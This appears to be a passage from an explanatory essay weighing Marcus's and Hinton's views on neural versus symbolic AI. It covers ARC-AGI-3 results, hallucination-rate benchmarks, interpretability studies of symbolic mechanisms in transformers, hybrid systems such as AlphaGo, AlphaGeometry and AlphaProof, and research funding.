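ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. At its highest effort setting, with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency, because a program that solves a game by trying everything needs many more actions.

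In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record objects, rules and plans. One entry reads "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. P is a variable with a value, much like the y = 12 in Marcus's algebra example, and nobody had built the notation into the model. In a separate trial that did allow code, Astra wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver and a model of how the guards patrol.

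This is strong evidence that a network can handle new situations without built-in symbols. The games are still simpler than NetHack in one respect, because the same action always has the same effect, whereas NetHack relies heavily on chance.

### Guessing

Truthfulness still varies widely from one model to another. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates what it calls a hallucination rate. As defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate is

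wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gives wrong answers to 10 and says it does not know the other 30. It is wrong on 10 per cent of all questions, but its hallucination rate is 25 per cent, because it guessed on 10 of the 40 it could not answer.

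In autumn 2026 the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI figures predate an October update that removed questions that had become easy for the models, so the comparison with Google's models is rough. A rate of 51 per cent does not mean that GPT-6 Astra gets half of all questions wrong. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 out of 100, which works out at roughly 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test first appeared.

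The recall test measures what a network has learned, without help from a search engine. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, but on the recall test it still guessed on about half of the questions it could not answer, so Marcus was right that more capable models do not automatically become more truthful. Yet Gemini 4 Argon, also a neural network, seldom guesses, so a network apparently does not need a symbolic component to learn to decline questions it cannot answer.

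### What the networks learned inside

None of these scores shows how a network gets its answers. It might have learned something like variables and rules during training. Marcus proposed in 2020 that researchers look inside successful networks to find out, and several have now done so.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it two short sequences that followed the same pattern, then the start of a third to complete. For example, after "moon salt moon" and "lamp tree lamp", it should complete "frog door" with "frog". This pattern is ABA. They also tested ABB, the pattern of the "la ta ta" that Marcus played to babies. They picked the words at random, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. The model got 95 per cent right.

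The researchers looked for the answer in the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found three kinds at work:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words in an example and mark each by its role, A or B, whatever the word is.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the sequence of roles to predict which role comes next.
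- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that has that role in the unfinished sequence and produce it.

In programming terms, A is a variable, "frog" is its value, and the retrieval heads look up the value.

To test whether the heads carry roles, the team wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word had role A in one and role B in the other, then copied a head's activity from one prompt into the other. If the model switched to the answer the other pattern would give, the head must have been carrying the role and not just the word. Disabling heads gave further evidence that the model depends on them for this task.

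Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where such mechanisms come from. They trained small transformers from scratch on the same patterns and measured the average activity for each role at the last word of the example, e_A and e_B. Then they changed the activity z at that position to

z − e_A + e_B

which should turn an A into a B. The flip rate is how often the model then gave the answer for the other pattern. It depended heavily on how varied the training data were.

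| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 examples | 100% |
| 50 different words | 0% |
| 100 different words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 different words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more different words | close to 100% |

The models trained on 100 words and two patterns gave correct answers on new examples despite the low flip rate. They had learned a statistical shortcut, which only much longer training replaced with something like a symbolic mechanism. A high score on familiar material therefore does not show that a network has learned the rule.

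Li and Webb also trained models on data in which each word appeared only as A or only as B, then swapped the roles in the test. The models failed with a small vocabulary but succeeded with a larger one. This was true even of multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network in Marcus's binary-number experiment. His network may therefore have failed mainly because its four examples were too few and too alike.

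Marcus can still fairly reply that the babies in his 1999 experiment picked up the pattern after about two minutes of listening, while these networks needed thousands of examples. People may be born with machinery that a network has to build from a lot of data.

The evidence so far is a partial match by Marcus's 2020 scoring rule. In the sequence task, parts of Llama3 correspond well to a variable, a binding and an operation. In multiplication, the small Qwen model's errors look more like a mixture of approximations than a rule applied to digits, though nobody has yet traced them to particular parts of the network. Marcus expected a partial match, and it supports his bet on variable binding. It gives less support to building the machinery in, since Li and Webb's networks learned it from varied data without any special design. Hinton could add that the A and B inside these models are patterns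 of activity across many units, which is what he said would lie between the input and output symbols.

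## Where have systems that combine networks and symbols succeeded?

Hybrid systems have beaten the world's best Go players, solved Olympiad geometry problems at the level of a gold medallist and produced proofs that a computer can check line by line. They divide the work differently. In AlphaGo, a symbolic procedure controls the process and calls neural networks. In AlphaProof, a network proposes steps and a symbolic program checks them. In recent chatbots, the language model controls the process and calls programs as needed. The division matters because Hinton's joke about petrol engines was about hybrids in which the symbolic part has control.

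### AlphaGo's tree search

A Go player has about 250 legal moves on each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every line of play. AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, narrows the search with two networks, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position.

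An ordinary program, the tree search, keeps a record of the moves it has explored. In each position s it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of lines that start with that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A higher P therefore gives a move a larger bonus, which shrinks each time the search tries that move. When the search reaches a new position, it combines the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, then updates the averages along the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

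AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Without any search, its policy network won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, the best open-source Go program of the time.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network just played its most probable move. A 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games, so with a gap of more than 2,000 points, the network alone would almost never beat the full program. Its rating was still close to the 3,144 of the complete 2015 AlphaGo. But the network had also learned from search, because training after self-play games shifted its probabilities towards the moves the search favoured.

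Chess shows a similar pattern. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that, without search, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. It learned from positions evaluated by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, which combines a network with tree search. The ratings come from different groups of opponents, so the size of the gaps between them means little. Stockfish has also used a small neural network to evaluate positions since 2020.

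These programs are hard to reconcile with Hinton's joke, because the search controls the process, the network guides it, and the combination is much stronger than the network alone. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years before Hinton gave the interview.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system from January 2024, alternates between a language model and a symbolic engine that applies the rules of geometry. It can prove, for example, that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C.

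1. The engine derives everything it can from the given facts. It does not reach the conclusion.
2. The language model suggests an extra point, D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine tries again. BD now equals DC, so the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, and the angles at B and C must be equal.

Harder problems need several rounds. The engine cannot choose the extra points by itself, because there are infinitely many possibilities. The language model learned to choose them by training, without any human proofs, on about 100 million theorems that the engine had generated from random diagrams.

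*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) then added an older symbolic technique that turns a diagram into polynomial equations.

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
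| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Engine with Wu's method | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 |

An average gold medallist would solve about 26. The engine contributed more than half of AlphaGeometry's total, and the network added 11 problems the engine could not solve. The network's advantage over the stronger symbolic system is smaller, at six problems (27 against 21). GPT-4 added only one problem, although it was a far more general model, so the network's training on the engine's own theorems evidently mattered a great deal.

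Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that the system solved 42 of 50 problems from 25 years of Olympiads. Its symbolic engine alone solved 16, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved none. When the team had its language models write whole proofs without the engine, most of the steps were valid, but the models could not complete a proof. The researchers thought language models might one day manage without such tools, but that for now the tools would "stay essential for math applications".

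The hybrid's lead on Olympiad problems lasted only about a year and a half. In July 2025, general models writing in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard and also solved that year's geometry problem.

### Proofs checked by Lean

In the proof checker Lean, a user starts with a goal and changes it with commands called tactics. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes "P and Q", which leaves "Q and P" as the goal. Another splits that goal into two, Q and P, and both follow from the assumption.

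DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to choose the tactics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-billion-parameter network that reads Lean's current list of facts and goals, suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. A tree search tries the suggestions, and Lean carries them out or rejects them. AlphaProof loses one point of reward for every tactic, which encourages short proofs. For practice, a language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

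At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, bringing their combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days per solution. It could not have scored without Lean, which defines the moves it can make and checks whether it has succeeded.

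In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), Marcus welcomed the result as proof that networks and symbols can work together. He also called it "a kind of cheat" that people had first translated the Olympiad problems into formal language. AlphaProof avoids the difficulty LeCun raised about discrete symbols by keeping logic outside the network. Training needs only the result of Lean's check on each attempt, and it makes gradual adjustments only to the network's weights. LeCun's objection therefore applies to building logic into a network, which is only one way to make a hybrid.

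By 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of new research results. OpenAI's November result on the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, comes with a proof in Lean. The result is that transforming n numbers takes about n√(log n) operations in the standard model of linear circuits, compared with about n log n for the usual fast method. Lean provides the reliability that Marcus wanted from symbols, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Readers cannot tell from a finished proof how much the AI relied on Lean while searching for it.

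### Is AlphaFold 2 a hybrid?

Marcus also counts AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a successful combination of networks and symbols. In an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he called AlphaFold "a neurosymbolic system" and pointed to the Nobel Prize that two of its developers shared in 2024. He calls it that because its designers gave it a built-in way to represent the three-dimensional structure of molecules.

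AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence of amino acids and looks up related sequences in databases. A network then treats each amino acid as a small rigid object and adjusts its position and orientation until the structure is complete. Critics of Marcus's reading can call this ordinary deep learning, because the positions and orientations are continuous numbers, learned weights determine how they change, and no separate engine applies rules to variables. Designers often fit a network to its subject. Image networks, for example, apply the same weights to every part of a picture, and people don't usually call those networks symbolic for that reason.

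AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped AlphaFold 2's rigid objects and predicts atomic coordinates directly, with results at least as good, so the built-in representation was apparently useful but not essential. AlphaFold 2 fits a broad definition of a hybrid because its database search is a conventional program. But it is weaker evidence for Marcus than AlphaGeometry, where researchers could remove the network and count the problems the symbolic engine solved alone.

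### Language models that run programs

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a code interpreter in 2023. The model writes a short Python program as part of its text. Software around the model runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. Models can use a search engine in the same way, by writing a query instead of a program. The model controls when to use a tool, what input to give it and what to do with the result, which is the reverse of the arrangement Hinton mocked.

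Marcus nevertheless saw tool use as a victory over Hinton. In July 2025, he argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had adopted his approach without admitting it. The essay gives another version of Hinton's remark, in which Hinton tells a G7 audience in 2018 that recent progress came from data and not from "people putting programs inside". Marcus says that a code interpreter does exactly that. Four of the G7's members are European countries, so this may be the talk that Marcus had earlier said was given to European Union leaders.

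Marcus's main evidence was a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4. It showed results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from more than 100 disciplines. Grok 4 scored 25.4 per cent without tools and 38.6 per cent with them, Scientific American reported, while a version that runs several agents reached 44.4 per cent. Marcus also thought the chart showed diminishing returns from training without tools, though he noted that the units on one axis were unclear.

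The tools clearly helped, but they included web search as well as code, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point gain came from computing by rules. Without tools, Grok 4 still reached about two-thirds of the score it got with them.

Marcus has good support for calling such a system a hybrid. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, says that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, and that AlphaGo was too. The usual reply is that using a calculator does not make a system symbolic, any more than owning one changes how a person thinks. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one reader described the essay as a surrender and wrote that, by that standard, the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022.

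Both sides can be right, because Marcus is describing the whole system and his critics are describing the network inside it. Hinton's main argument was also about the network. Marcus did not invent the hybrid position after the fact, since he called deep learning "one tool among many" in a 2018 paper. But in that paper he wanted symbolic systems to handle inference and abstraction. In a chatbot with a code interpreter, the network does most of the inference and abstraction, and Python does the calculation. Marcus wrote in the 2025 essay that keeping language models at the core "may be a mistake".

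Another reply is that the gains came mostly from larger, better-trained networks. A code interpreter is only as useful as the programs a model writes for it, and early language models wrote poor code. Their poor code also weakens Marcus's charge that Hinton's hostility probably delayed the code interpreter by years. The geometry results partly support this reply. The symbolic engine solved only one more problem with GPT-4's suggestions than it did alone, but 11 more with those from AlphaGeometry's specially trained network. However, that network was specialized for geometry, and the symbolic engine had generated its training data. Reasoning models also learn from problems whose answers a program can check. Symbolic programs can therefore contribute a lot during training even when the finished network works alone.

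Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Nature, in an article that Scientific American republished, that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element "is probably a mistake". His "bitter lesson" is that general methods which use more computing power eventually beat human knowledge written into a program. According to Zuckerman's notes in *Govern or Be Governed*, Marcus told a 2025 conference that Sutton had apologized for doubting him about scaling. Both reports could be true, since Sutton could doubt that larger language models are enough and still reject hand-written rules. Because the bitter lesson counts search among the methods that benefit from more computing power, it is a stronger objection to AlphaGeometry's hand-written rules than to AlphaGo's tree search.

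### Where the money went

Hinton's remark was advice about funding, and private investors largely acted as he recommended. The journalist Karen Hao, whom Marcus quotes, writes that AI funding has grown "almost exclusively in the pure connectionist direction", meaning neural networks. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced the largest single plan, Stargate, to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

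European governments kept funding research that uses symbols. In 2020 the European Union began funding TAILOR, a research network for combining learning, optimization and reasoning, with about €12 million. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has around €14.8 billion for 2026 and 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Horizon Europe gains €500m boost as EU expands research agenda* (2026). That total is small compared with Stargate, and it covers every field, including energy and biodiversity, with no separate budget line for neurosymbolic AI.

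None of this public support has produced a leading general system. The strongest ones in late 2026 are private companies' large language models, and most of these models can also use tools. Marcus argues that hybrids never had a fair chance. He told Hoffmann that venture capitalists want to invest only in language models and that "there's no oxygen left for anything else".

The shortage was real, but some hybrid projects had ample resources. IBM backs neurosymbolic research as a route to general intelligence, and DeepMind had Google's money and computers for its hybrids. AlphaProof's main training run alone used the equivalent of 4,000 specialized chips for 20 days. Such projects produced systems that excel at narrow tasks. Investors also had some reason to prefer deep learning, since symbolic AI had received decades of government money before deep learning became dominant.

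The funding record shows that investing in neural networks succeeded, but nobody tested what hybrids would have achieved with the same money. Success attracts investment, which makes further success more likely, so the size of the gap between the two approaches does not measure the merit of the ideas.

The record also doesn't support the stronger advice that any further spending on symbols would be a mistake. Lean grew out of symbolic research at Microsoft, and volunteers built much of the mathematical library that AlphaProof relied on. Two older proof checkers, Rocq and Isabelle, came largely from publicly funded European institutions. This work cost very little compared with training large language models, and it provided a way to check the networks' proofs.
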